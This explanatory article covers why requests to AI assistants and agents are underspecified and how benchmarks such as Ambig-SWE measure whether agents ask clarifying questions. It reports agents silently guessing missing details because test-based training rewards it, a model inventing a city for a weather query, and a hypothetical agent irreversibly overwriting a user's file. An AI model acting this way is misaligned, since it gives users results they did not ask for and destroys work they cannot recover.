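# Telling AI systems what you want, and asking for a plan before they act

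## What a request to an AI system leaves out

A person gives an AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, an instruction in ordinary language. The instruction nearly always leaves out part of what the person wants, and the system fills the gaps by asking, looking things up or guessing. Software engineers had the same problem with their customers long before language models existed. Researchers now take much of the vocabulary they apply to AI from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with this problem.

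Take the request "make me a spreadsheet for our household budget". Whoever fills it, person or machine, has to settle a number of points on which those eight words give no guidance:

- the period (a calendar year, the rest of this year, or stretches from one payday to the next)
- the currency, and what to do with a bill in a second one
- the categories, how many of them, and whether a restaurant meal counts as food or as leisure
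- whether the sheet records past spending or sets limits on future spending
- whether to start a new file, extend last year's, or overwrite it

A *requirement* is a condition the result must meet for the user to accept it, and an *unstated requirement* is one that the request leaves out. The list of unstated requirements has no natural end. The prompt "add photo sharing to my app" could leave thousands of requirements unstated, according to *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), an article in which the code-hosting company GitHub introduces a tool for AI-assisted programming.

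A request can leave out many details without harm. The household, for example, would accept any font and almost any order of columns. A request is *underspecified* when it fits several results but the user would accept only some of them.

Some researchers define "underspecified" more narrowly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous when it has more than one reading, and underspecified when the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are missing. By that definition, "budget" is ambiguous because it could mean a record or a set of limits, while a missing rent figure makes the request underspecified. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test built on programming tasks, counts only missing information that would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. The broad sense is more useful for following a request through to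 the finished work, because a household that gets the wrong spreadsheet is equally badly off in all these cases.

### Why a detail is missing

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for producing test tasks with information missing, sorts the gaps by content into four categories: the goal (what to deliver and what counts as finished), constraints (thresholds, limits, methods), inputs (which file, which database) and context (background a newcomer lacks, such as who "the team" is). The budget request has gaps in all four. A system can use these categories to identify what it could ask about, but not whether the user could answer. That depends on why the detail is missing.

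Often the user knows the missing detail but did not say it. The household earns and spends in euros, so nobody there would think to mention the currency. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people can communicate well without spelling everything out if they share an understanding of what they leave out, and that confusion follows if they don't. One partner could make this request of the other and get the right currency and the right file. An AI system that has never seen the household's accounts lacks that shared background, but a plain question is enough to fill the gap. The user can answer "Which currency?" or "May I overwrite last year's file?" in one word, even if they had never imagined that anyone would overwrite the file.

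In other cases the user knows what they want but cannot put it into words. Suppose one partner has kept the budget for years and has a firm sense of how many categories they will keep filling in. If the system asks how much detail they want, they say "not too much", which is too vague to act on. If it shows them March twice, once with eight categories and once with thirty, they can choose. The *Software Requirements* chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping* opens with a client who tells the business analyst that she can't describe what she needs but will know it when she sees it. Analysts dread hearing this because it suggests that the team will have to guess at the software and then be told to try again. That dread makes sense when each attempt takes weeks of programming, but a sample sheet for one month takes much less work to redo.

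Requirements engineers tend to use one term for both of these cases. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines tacit knowledge as whatever a customer has but does not pass to the analyst, for any reason. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023), a study of software for ship inspectors, uses the term "unknown knowns" for things users know, whether or not they realise it, but have not yet articulated. Grouping the cases is reasonable for an analyst who can spend an afternoon with the customer and try several approaches. An AI system has to choose whether to send a question or a draft next, and that choice depends partly on whether the user could answer the question.

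A request can also leave out details that the user has not decided. The couple may never have settled whether each partner's personal spending belongs in the household budget. The AI system can't get the answer by asking, because they don't have one yet, but the question might prompt them to discuss it. They might also make up their minds when they see a draft that lists one partner's new bicycle with the groceries.

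In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat helping people work out what they want as a separate problem from getting them to say what they already want. In their example, a user asks for a personal essay, finds the first draft wrong and requests "a unique tone", but can't say what kind when the assistant asks. The user finds a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant, and realises only after several more turns that they want something emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

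Their formal version of the idea is short. Let Iₜ be the set of requirements the user can state at turn t of the conversation, and R(Iₜ) the set of refinements the user has not formed but would adopt if the conversation brought them up. The user can voice only what is in Iₜ. After each response from the assistant,

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {the members of R(Iₜ) that the response asks about directly or shows in a draft}.

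So an open question ("how should I treat personal spending?") can leave the set of requirements unchanged, while a question that offers a concrete option ("should each of you have a separate allowance?") can add to it. The model doesn't cover people who change their minds, because a requirement never drops out of the set. It is also built on the assumption that the user already leans towards the refinement. Kim and colleagues concede that some users have no initial direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. A household with no view on categories, for example, may adopt the ones in the first draft.

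*A Rational Design Process*, an early essay by Parnas and Clements on why software projects never run as the textbooks prescribe, describes two of these difficulties. The people who commission a system usually do not know exactly what they want, and they cannot tell the designers what they do know. The wording of a request rarely shows an AI system which difficulty it is facing. Three households can type the same eight words even though one has a fixed list of categories and forgot to attach it, another would recognise a good list but couldn't write one, and a third has never thought about categories.

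### Why a wrong assumption costs an agent more

A chat assistant replies in text, and the user decides what to do with the reply. An *agent* is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, to complete a task. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the difference as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs something from a person. Given the budget request, a chat assistant might suggest categories and a few formulas to paste in. An agent might open the folder, read last year's file, create a new workbook, import the bank records, write the formulas and check the totals.

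An agent can fill some gaps in a request by looking up the answer instead of asking the user for it, such as by checking last year's file for the currency. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, but it can offer to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Other gaps concern preferences or intent, which only the user can settle. Anthropic says it is still working on the challenge of helping its models tell the two kinds apart.

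Now suppose the household budgets from payday to payday, starting on the 25th, but the system defaults to calendar months. In a chat, the user sees the heading "January" and corrects it in half a minute. By the time the user notices an agent's mistake, the agent has built twelve monthly sheets, sorted a year of transactions into them, and added totals and a chart, all based on the wrong dates. The time and computation spent undoing or redoing such work is called *rework*, and it grows with the number of steps the agent took before anyone noticed. If the agent also overwrote last year's file and nobody kept a copy, rework can't recover it.

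*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes agent tasks that run to hundreds of actions, in which a single wrong assumption early on can cascade into irreversible errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they rarely catch or reverse one early mistake, rather than because they make many. Its argument covers mistakes of every sort, and wrong guesses about what the user wants are probably among the harder ones to catch, because the formulas in the workbook still work, the totals still add up, and nothing else there contradicts the guess.

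Questions are also more disruptive with an agent than in a chat, where the user is present and expects some back and forth. Pu and colleagues note that a question from an agent working largely on its own interrupts a person who was doing something else and holds up the work until the reply comes, and that too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. Both asking and not asking therefore cause more trouble with an agent than in a chat. This is one reason some products offer a plan mode, in which the agent may read and ask questions but may not change anything until the user approves its plan.

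### Goal, requirement, specification and plan

People mix up goals, specifications and plans, which causes a good deal of confusion about what to ask for or approve. A *goal* is the reason behind the requirements. A *specification* is a written statement of what the result must do and how to tell when the work is complete. A *plan* is a list of the steps an agent intends to take, written before it takes them.

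| | In the household budget |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Stop running short in the days before payday. |
| Requirement | On any day, either partner can see whether the joint account covers the bills due before the next payday. |
| Specification | A new workbook in euros, with one sheet per pay period starting on the 25th. One cell shows the balance minus the bills still due in that period, and turns red below zero. Last year's file stays unchanged. Check: with a balance of 500 and bills of 600, the cell shows −100 in red. |
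| Plan | Read last year's file. Copy its categories into a new workbook. Build the sheet for one pay period and test the cell with made-up figures. Repeat the sheet for the rest of the year. Import the bank records. |

The line between requirement and specification is the least obvious of these. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, draws it by location. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold out in the world: the lift comes when somebody presses the button. A specification is narrower, and gives the builder enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about that world. A third ingredient connects them, namely the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Jackson writes the relation as

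E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for those facts, S for the specification and R for the requirement. If E is true and the machine behaves as S demands, R follows.

For the budget, E includes the dates on which salaries arrive and rent goes out, and the assumption that both partners enter what they spend. If one of them stops doing so, the household can run short of money even though the workbook still meets its specification. Jackson warns of this kind of failure, in which the software satisfies its specification but the results are not what anyone intended. A request can also omit part of E. The user may describe the spreadsheet perfectly but never mention that one partner only opens files on a phone.

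Parnas and Clements offer a test for a written set of requirements: every statement in it should hold for all acceptable products, and any product that satisfies every statement should be acceptable. "Use a pivot table" fails the first condition if the household would be just as happy without one. The original eight-word request fails the second, since many spreadsheets would satisfy it and still be useless to this couple. Parnas and Clements add that the document should mark where information is not yet available. A specification can therefore include an undecided matter, as in "personal spending: not decided".

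The boundary between specification and plan varies from product to product. In GitHub's tool, the specification covers what to build and why, and the plan covers technical choices such as the software architecture. The tool's documentation, *Spec Kit*, lists the stages as specification, plan, tasks and implementation, so the concrete steps appear only at the tasks stage. A plan as the table defines it includes parts of both the plan and tasks stages. GitHub argues that the "what" stays fairly stable while the "how" can change, and that separating them avoids expensive rewrites. This is a company's case for its own tool, and the article gives no measurements to support it. The distinction is still useful to someone about to approve a plan, because every step can be sensible even when the specification has the wrong payday.

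### How researchers test for the missing piece

To test how an AI system handles missing information, researchers usually take a task with complete instructions and remove some of the information. They give what they removed to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and shares the information only when asked. They then check whether the system asks for it and whether the answer helps it complete the task.

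Removing a phrase from a task sometimes leaves a different task that is complete in itself. For example, "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users". Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on each shortened task and use a language model to filter out such cases. In the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the simulated user answers only from the full task description, and says it doesn't have the information if the answer isn't there.

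A simulated user of this type already has the answer and can state it, so it can stand in for the household that forgot to mention the euro, but it is a poor model of the couple who have not yet decided about the bicycle. Kim and colleagues built their simulated user for that second situation. It starts with a few vague wishes and stays vague until the assistant shows or names something close to what it would want.

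## Why people find it hard to say what they want

People who use ordinary software rarely have to describe what they want from scratch. A budgeting app has a box for income, a list of categories and a button for adding a bill because its designer has already worked out what people need to decide when they keep a budget. A chatbot or an agent usually starts with an empty text box, so users have to work this out themselves, often for the first time.

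### The gulf of envisioning

Software designers often use a model by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in which a person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out which actions would carry it out, performs them, and then looks at the result and judges it. Two well-known trouble spots in the model are the "gulf of execution", where people can't work out how to make the machine do what they intend, and the "gulf of evaluation", where they can't tell what it has done.

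*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers have mostly taken it for granted that users have already formed an intention. A person who clicks the "Bold" button already knows that they want bold type. With a language model, the user does almost nothing except put their intention into words, so a stage that designers could once skip becomes the difficult one. The paper uses the term *gulf of envisioning* for the distance between what a person has in mind at the start and a prompt that would produce a good result. It divides this gulf into three gaps.

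Subramonyam and colleagues define the *capability gap* as the difficulty of turning a goal into a procedure that the model could carry out. Not knowing what the system can do is part of this difficulty. The household's goal is to stop running short before payday. An agent could go through a year of bank records, pick out recurring bills and forecast the daily balance until the next salary arrives. The couple ask for a budget spreadsheet instead, because they have seen other people use one.

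Even experienced people can find it hard to say what they want, because they do some tasks so habitually that they can no longer list the steps. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Doing a task reminds people of the small precautions they take. The partner who has kept the budget for years may set aside a twelfth of the car insurance every month, but remember this only with the budget sheet open.

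The *instruction gap* is the gap between having an intention and wording it so that the model produces the right thing. Suppose the couple add "keep it simple". They mean few categories, but the same words could mean a single sheet, or no formulas that they can't follow. Subramonyam and colleagues add that people can understand the same request phrased in many ways, but a slight change of wording can lead a language model to a quite different output. Models released since they wrote, in 2023 and early 2024, may be less sensitive to phrasing, but "keep it simple" would still be ambiguous.

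The *intentionality gap* appears when people have to judge a result without having formed an idea of what it should contain. If the couple had built the workbook themselves, they would have developed a fair idea of this by planning it, trying things and revising them. Because they stated only a goal, they have little to compare the finished workbook with. They may accept its twelve tidy sheets and chart without noticing that it has no place for bills that come once a year. This differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, because the couple can have this problem even if the workbook is perfectly easy to read.

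Users can narrow all three gaps by imagining the work in some detail before they write the prompt, which Subramonyam and colleagues call envisioning. In their example, the short prompt is "Write a toast for Taylor". A user who has thought about it asks for a heartwarming toast of about five minutes, for a best friend's retirement party, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. Thinking this through takes effort, and the short prompt is a sensible choice if any decent toast will do.

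Users can also send the short prompt and correct what comes back. The result takes time to read, and people tend to become attached to the first solution they see. They then make small improvements to it, when a quite different one might have suited them better. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect those with the vaguest intentions are most prone to this. For example, a couple who receive a workbook organised by category may spend an hour renaming the categories and never consider a forecast of the bank balance.

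Subramonyam and colleagues support thinking first by citing an early study of artists who made still-life drawings. Artists who handled and rearranged the objects and looked at them from several sides produced work that experts judged more original, and they had more professional success years later. But the better artists may simply have been more curious. The gulf of envisioning is a theory that Subramonyam and colleagues build from cognitive science and apply to three existing interfaces. It explains how requests go wrong but doesn't establish how often each gap is the cause.

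### Things people know but cannot tell

*Tacit Knowing*, by the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), offers an older explanation for part of the instruction gap. People can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. Polanyi argues that this is because they attend to the ride as a whole and only rely on the many small muscular movements that make it up. People can describe what they attend to, but they often can't describe what they merely rely on. If cyclists switch their attention to the movements, they ride worse.

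Recognition works in the same way. A description of a familiar face will fit many other people, yet we can pick the person out at a glance. The partner who can choose between two sample months but can't say how much detail they want may be relying on the number of columns, the amount of scrolling and other details, while noticing only the overall impression.

Polanyi describes how the British police helped witnesses convey a face they could not put into words. They kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and the witness picked those closest to the face they remembered. The police then assembled a composite picture, which they used as one clue among others. Even a real photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only in a film of him walking about. Likewise, a sample month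 may work better with the household's own transactions than with invented ones.

Some tacit knowledge does yield to patient questioning. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. But putting knowledge into words doesn't make the words sufficient. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle *a* at speed *v* must turn towards that side along a curve of radius *r*, where

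r ∝ v²/a.

Nobody can ride a bicycle just by learning the rule for keeping balance. Polanyi concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. If he is right, no specification can be complete on its own, because whoever carries it out must bring understanding that it doesn't contain. A household that asks a builder to "fit everything on one screen" still leaves the builder to judge what the household could do without.

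### Preferences that form during the choice

In Polanyi's examples there is something to find, since the witness did see a face. Psychologists who study decisions came to doubt that this is generally true of preferences. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review article from 1995, sets out the experiments behind that doubt. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where they offered people pairs of bets such as this:

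- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

People were offered two bets, one with better odds and the other with a larger prize. Both paid nine chips on average, and each chip was worth 25 cents. Each person first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but they put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize about 88% of the time. Among people who had chosen the bet with better odds, 87% still put a higher price on the other one. According to Slovic, people look mainly at the odds when they choose, but when they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough.

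If both questions revealed a preference that people already had, the answers should agree. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but they still got the reversals. In a later experiment with options closer to everyday life, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference in this way.

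Slovic concludes that when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", and the way somebody asks the question affects what they construct. But experimenters eventually stopped preferences from reversing between questions in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. The couple aren't constructing a preference when they say that they budget in euros, but the level of detail they want is more likely to be constructed. "How many minutes a week would you spend on this?" and "Which of these two sheets do you prefer?" might lead to different numbers of categories, and it isn't obvious which answer an AI system should trust.

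In their book *The Construction of Preference*, which shares its title with Slovic's earlier review, Lichtenstein and Slovic raise the possibility that people also form preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. For a couple with no view on categories, the first draft is such a cue. Slovic's review touches on a similar worry in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options to a patient also helps form the patient's preference. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that doctors should do this consciously and take care not to dominate.

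Preferences that people form while making a decision may not last. In experiments that Simon (2008) ran with colleagues, people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but the shift had disappeared within 15 minutes in one experiment and by a week later in another. The researchers think people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But these people had a baseline to return to, so their preferences weren't wholly made up for the occasion. An answer that a user gives an AI system while settling one matter may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

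People who build things for themselves often find out what they want by building. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko et al., 2011) reviews research on people who write programs for their own purposes, including anyone who puts formulas in a spreadsheet. These people may not know their requirements at the outset and may discover them only as the program takes shape. They are rarely interested in writing their requirements down, since the program is just a means to something else, and they may not even be conscious of them. Some professional teams expect requirements to emerge late and plan for it, but people writing programs for themselves are unlikely to plan this way.

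Ko and colleagues add that such requirements are easier to understand than a customer's, because they are the programmer's own, and also more likely to change, because nobody else has to agree to them. Households are a partial exception, because one member often becomes the expert on a device and programs it for the rest, and the family then has to negotiate.

Delegating a task can hide the decisions it involves. A couple who build their own workbook have to decide whether a new bicycle counts as personal spending when they choose a column for it. If an agent sorts the transactions, it chooses the column, and the couple may never learn that there was a decision to make.

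### Evidence from 400,000 coding sessions

The psychology research above is largely based on bets, bicycles and surveys. The largest body of evidence on people who direct an agent comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The company analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns, with its coding agent, Claude Code. About 235,000 people took part between October 2025 and April 2026.

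A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions in it and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done. Execution decisions were about details such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. In the budget example, the couple would usually decide that each sheet runs from payday to payday, and the agent would usually choose the formulas.

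That leaves Claude with about 30% of the decisions about what to do and when the work is finished. Its share may be larger, because a model that lists decisions from a transcript could easily miss a default that nobody mentioned, such as calendar months. Claude also took more actions between messages when it did more of the planning, with about 16 per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. So Claude tended to do the most unsupervised work where the user had decided the least, and a wrong assumption there can affect more of the work before the user can correct it.

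Anthropic also had a model rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual case. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions on average, and a novice's about five.

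The measures of success also came from the transcripts. Anthropic used one model to judge whether the user had achieved what they set out to do, and others to look for evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the work, or the user saying the work was right. A session counted as a *verified success* if the first model judged it successful and there was at least one such piece of evidence. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions without a clear goal.

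| | Novice rating | Intermediate rating or higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, in sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, with little more for experts. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. These figures come from comparing sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. Anthropic says this matching only partly addresses the concern that experts differ from novices in other ways.

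The expertise rating in the table rests on three signals, one of which is how precisely users frame their directions. Precision is a reasonable signal to include because the model that does the rating has no access to users' qualifications, and precision is one of the few signs of knowledge in a transcript. A person who knows the reconciliation rules, for example, can state them. But the rating can't separate people who know a lot from people who word things well, so the table doesn't prove that clear instructions double the success rate. Precise wording might raise the success rate, or it might just come naturally to users who would have steered the agent well anyway.

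The other two signals are what the user asks Claude to verify, and whether the user corrects Claude more often than the reverse. Both could be linked to success for reasons other than skill in asking. A user who tells the agent to run the tests raises their own rating and also produces test results that count as hard evidence of success. A user whose session goes smoothly may look more competent to a model that has read it to the end. Requests for verification can't explain the whole difference, because novices also did worse on partial success, which needs no hard evidence. Even so, a model rated both the user and the outcome from the same transcripts. A stronger test would randomly assign people to write more or less detailed instructions, and have someone judge the results without seeing the conversation.

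Occupation is less open to this problem, because the model inferred it from evidence such as project files and vocabulary, not from the quality of the instructions. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, so training in programming seems to matter fairly little. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic thinks this may be because managers are skilled at directing others, or just because they tend to say so when they get what they asked for.

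Anthropic was studying its own product and couldn't observe whether anyone later used the work. The results fit the gulf of envisioning well enough, since people who understand a task should find it easier to break down and judge. How much they would gain from wording alone is unknown.

### Whether better models could infer what is missing

This difficulty may ease as models get better at working out what people mean, though more for some gaps than for others. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that further training can help models interpret underspecified prompts, and that models can come closer to a user's intention if they know more about the user. But they don't expect better models alone to solve such problems, and think that interfaces have to improve as well. They base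 this judgement on a review of the field, not an experiment.

AI systems can close most of the capability gap by inferring what people leave unsaid. A model that has learned how people forecast a bank balance can propose a forecast to a couple who only mentioned a budget. Users of Claude Code already leave about four fifths of the execution decisions to the agent. If the bank records show salaries arriving on the 25th, the couple doesn't need to tell the agent when they get paid.

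How well a model can close the instruction gap depends largely on what evidence the user has left of what they want. If last year's file has thirty categories and the couple stopped filling in twenty of them by February, a model can make a good guess at what "simple" means to them. It might do this even when that knowledge is tacit, meaning they couldn't have explained it themselves. Without such evidence, a model has to go by what most people want. If two households send the same eight words and the same files but want different things, any system that gives both the same workbook will disappoint one of them, however capable it is.

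Inference helps least with the intentionality gap. If the couple have never decided whether personal spending belongs in the household budget, there is no decision for a model to infer. The model could try to predict what they would decide if asked. But in Slovic's experiments, people's answers depended on how the question was asked, so a model that predicts the answer and also chooses how to present the options is partly making the decision itself. Even if it guesses well, the couple still need some idea of what they want in order to judge the workbook.

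Anthropic suggests tracking part of this over time by measuring whether the advantage of expert users shrinks. If it does, that would suggest that models are supplying judgement that users now have to bring. This would matter a great deal to someone who knows nothing about accounting, but less to the couple with the bicycle, who have enough expertise and only need to make up their minds.

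## What AI systems do with an incomplete request

If the household's request doesn't specify the budget period, an AI system can notice this and ask the couple or look for the answer in last year's file. It can also pick a likely default, such as calendar months, or build twelve calendar months without noticing that there was a choice to make. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews earlier research showing that chat systems sometimes hedge or refuse as well.

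The workbook has a sheet headed "January" whether the system chose calendar months deliberately or overlooked the alternative, so the couple can't tell which happened unless the system mentions its choice. A note such as "I used calendar months; tell me if you budget from payday" takes a few seconds to read, but the system can write it only if it identified the choice.

Researchers also have trouble telling whether a system noticed a gap in the request, because their tests mostly record whether it asked a question. A system that noticed the gap and chose a default without saying so gets the same mark as one that noticed nothing.

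### Why training favours guessing

Much of the training that turns a language model into a coding agent uses tasks with complete instructions and a single scored result. The model writes a program, automatic tests run it, and the score depends on whether the tests pass. Now take a task that happens to leave something out, and let *p* be the model's chance of passing if it guesses. Nobody is there to answer questions, so the expected scores are

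guess: *p*
stop and ask: 0

When no user is there to reply, guessing is the better policy even if the probability *p* that a guess passes is one in fifty. If a user could reply, and the model then passed with probability *q*, asking would be better whenever *q* was larger than *p* (ignoring the bother to the user). Tasks with complete instructions also favor acting without asking, because a model gains nothing by asking for information it already has.

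Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClarEval* that the standard tests of coding ability encourage models to guess what the user meant in order to raise their pass rates. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) blame an earlier stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. An agent uses a tool by writing a structured command with a value in each field, and a model trained this way tends to fill every field with something plausible. If a user asks about today's weather without naming a city, the model may choose one itself.

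Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper trained models in different ways to test them. The closest thing to such a test is *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), which trained a small model to write questions for a coding agent. The model was rewarded for questions that asked for useful information and that a user could plausibly answer. The agent solved 36.8% of a set of incomplete tasks with the small model's questions and about the same share with GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. So training can improve the questions a model asks, but this result doesn't show why other models ask so few, because the small model's only job was to ask questions.

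### A test on software issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues presented *Ambig-SWE* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports, or issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that check whether a code change fixes the problem, and human reviewers had already removed issues that were too vague.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then rewrote every issue as a short summary. Its instructions were to convey the general problem but to leave out so much that a coding agent could not solve it. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words on average. Each agent then worked under three conditions:

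- **Full:** the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent received only the summary, and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent received the summary and could question a simulated user. This was also GPT-4o, which had the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files that needed changing.

In the Interaction condition, the agent was told that the user had hidden details and that it had to ask for them. The comparison therefore measures how much an agent gains from asking, but not whether it would ask without being told to.

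The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from Anthropic, along with Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder, three models with published weights. Every model solved the fewest issues in Hidden, more in Interaction and the most in Full. Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to Hidden. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama reached 54%.

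These percentages show the Interaction score as a share of the Full score, not how much of the loss the agents recovered. Suppose an agent solves 60 issues in Full, 40 in Hidden and 54 in Interaction. Its Interaction score is 90% of its Full score, but it has recovered only 14 of the 20 issues it lost, or 70%. If it had solved 50 in Hidden, the same 54 would still be 90% of the Full score, but it would have recovered only 40% of the loss. One summary in the paper describes the 80% as a share of the performance gap, a stronger claim than the main text makes.

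Asking didn't reduce the number of steps either. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, and Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 either way. But *Ambig-SWE* didn't have users reject an agent's work and make it try again, so the step counts leave out the rework that follows a wrong guess.

#### Getting an answer and using it

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how much the agents learned from their questions. They used a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, representing its meaning. If *Q* is the vector for the summary and *P* the vector for everything the agent knew after its questions, the information gained is

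1 − cos(*P*, *Q*)

which is zero if the answers added nothing and grows as the two texts differ more in meaning.

Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.171 with about four questions per issue, and Qwen 3 Coder gained 0.179 with about six. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and Deepseek asked straight away, even about details that were in the code. Llama gained the least, at 0.101, because it asked few questions and worded them loosely, such as whether any workarounds existed.

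An agent can also get useful answers and do little with them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 gained almost the same amount of information (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen did slightly worse on issues where the user had told it which files to change, solving 52% of them compared with 55% of the rest. The two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, so the answers probably did no harm, but in the transcripts Qwen searched the code again for files that the user had already named.

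#### Noticing that something is missing

A separate experiment tested whether the agents could tell a complete issue from a stripped one. Each agent received one or the other at random and could either ask questions or start work. A neutral version of the instructions told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and two other versions encouraged questions more strongly. An agent that always asked, or never did, would be right about half the time.

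| Model | Stripped issues where it failed to ask (neutral) | Complete issues where it asked anyway (neutral) | Accuracy (neutral) | Best accuracy with any version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 74% | 89% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 60% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
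| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 48% | 52% |

Encouragement to ask questions helped the two Claude Sonnet models a good deal. Llama asked more often but got no better at telling stripped issues from complete ones. With the strongest encouragement, it asked about 94% of the stripped issues and 93% of the complete ones. Deepseek asked less often when the instructions encouraged it more, which is hard to explain. Qwen never asked under any version of the instructions, so for the main experiment the researchers had to add a separate stage in which it could write only questions.

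These are poor results given how bare the summaries were. But the researchers counted a gap as detected only if the agent asked about it within its first three turns, and an agent might notice a gap and investigate or guess instead of asking. Qwen did something like this on an issue about two-digit years in the Hidden condition, where it couldn't ask. It wrote that it should check what the issue referred to, recalled what several technical standards recommend, and settled on an interpretation that proved correct. The researchers suspect that such knowledge raised Qwen's Hidden score. They also say that some high Hidden scores may be due to data leakage, meaning that a model may have seen the published fixes during training.

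### Missing information in other kinds of work

Tests on other tasks have also found that models tend not to ask for missing information, though what they do instead varies somewhat. Wang and colleagues study the kind of failure that produced the invented city, using a test called NoisyToolBench. They took 200 clear instructions for using online tools, introduced faults, such as leaving out the time for an alarm, and checked whether models asked the question that each fault called for. OpenAI's o3-mini never did so by default. When the researchers prompted it to check for missing details and ask about them, it asked the right question in 78% of the cases where key information was missing. All eight models in the test are now old.

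When an AI system guesses wrong in programming, the code usually runs but doesn't do what the user wanted. Li and colleagues removed the goal or a technical condition from short programming problems, or replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when it had the clarifications and 9% when it had only the vague versions. They report this comparison only for GPT-4o, though they tested eleven coding agents on their questions, including GPT-5-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

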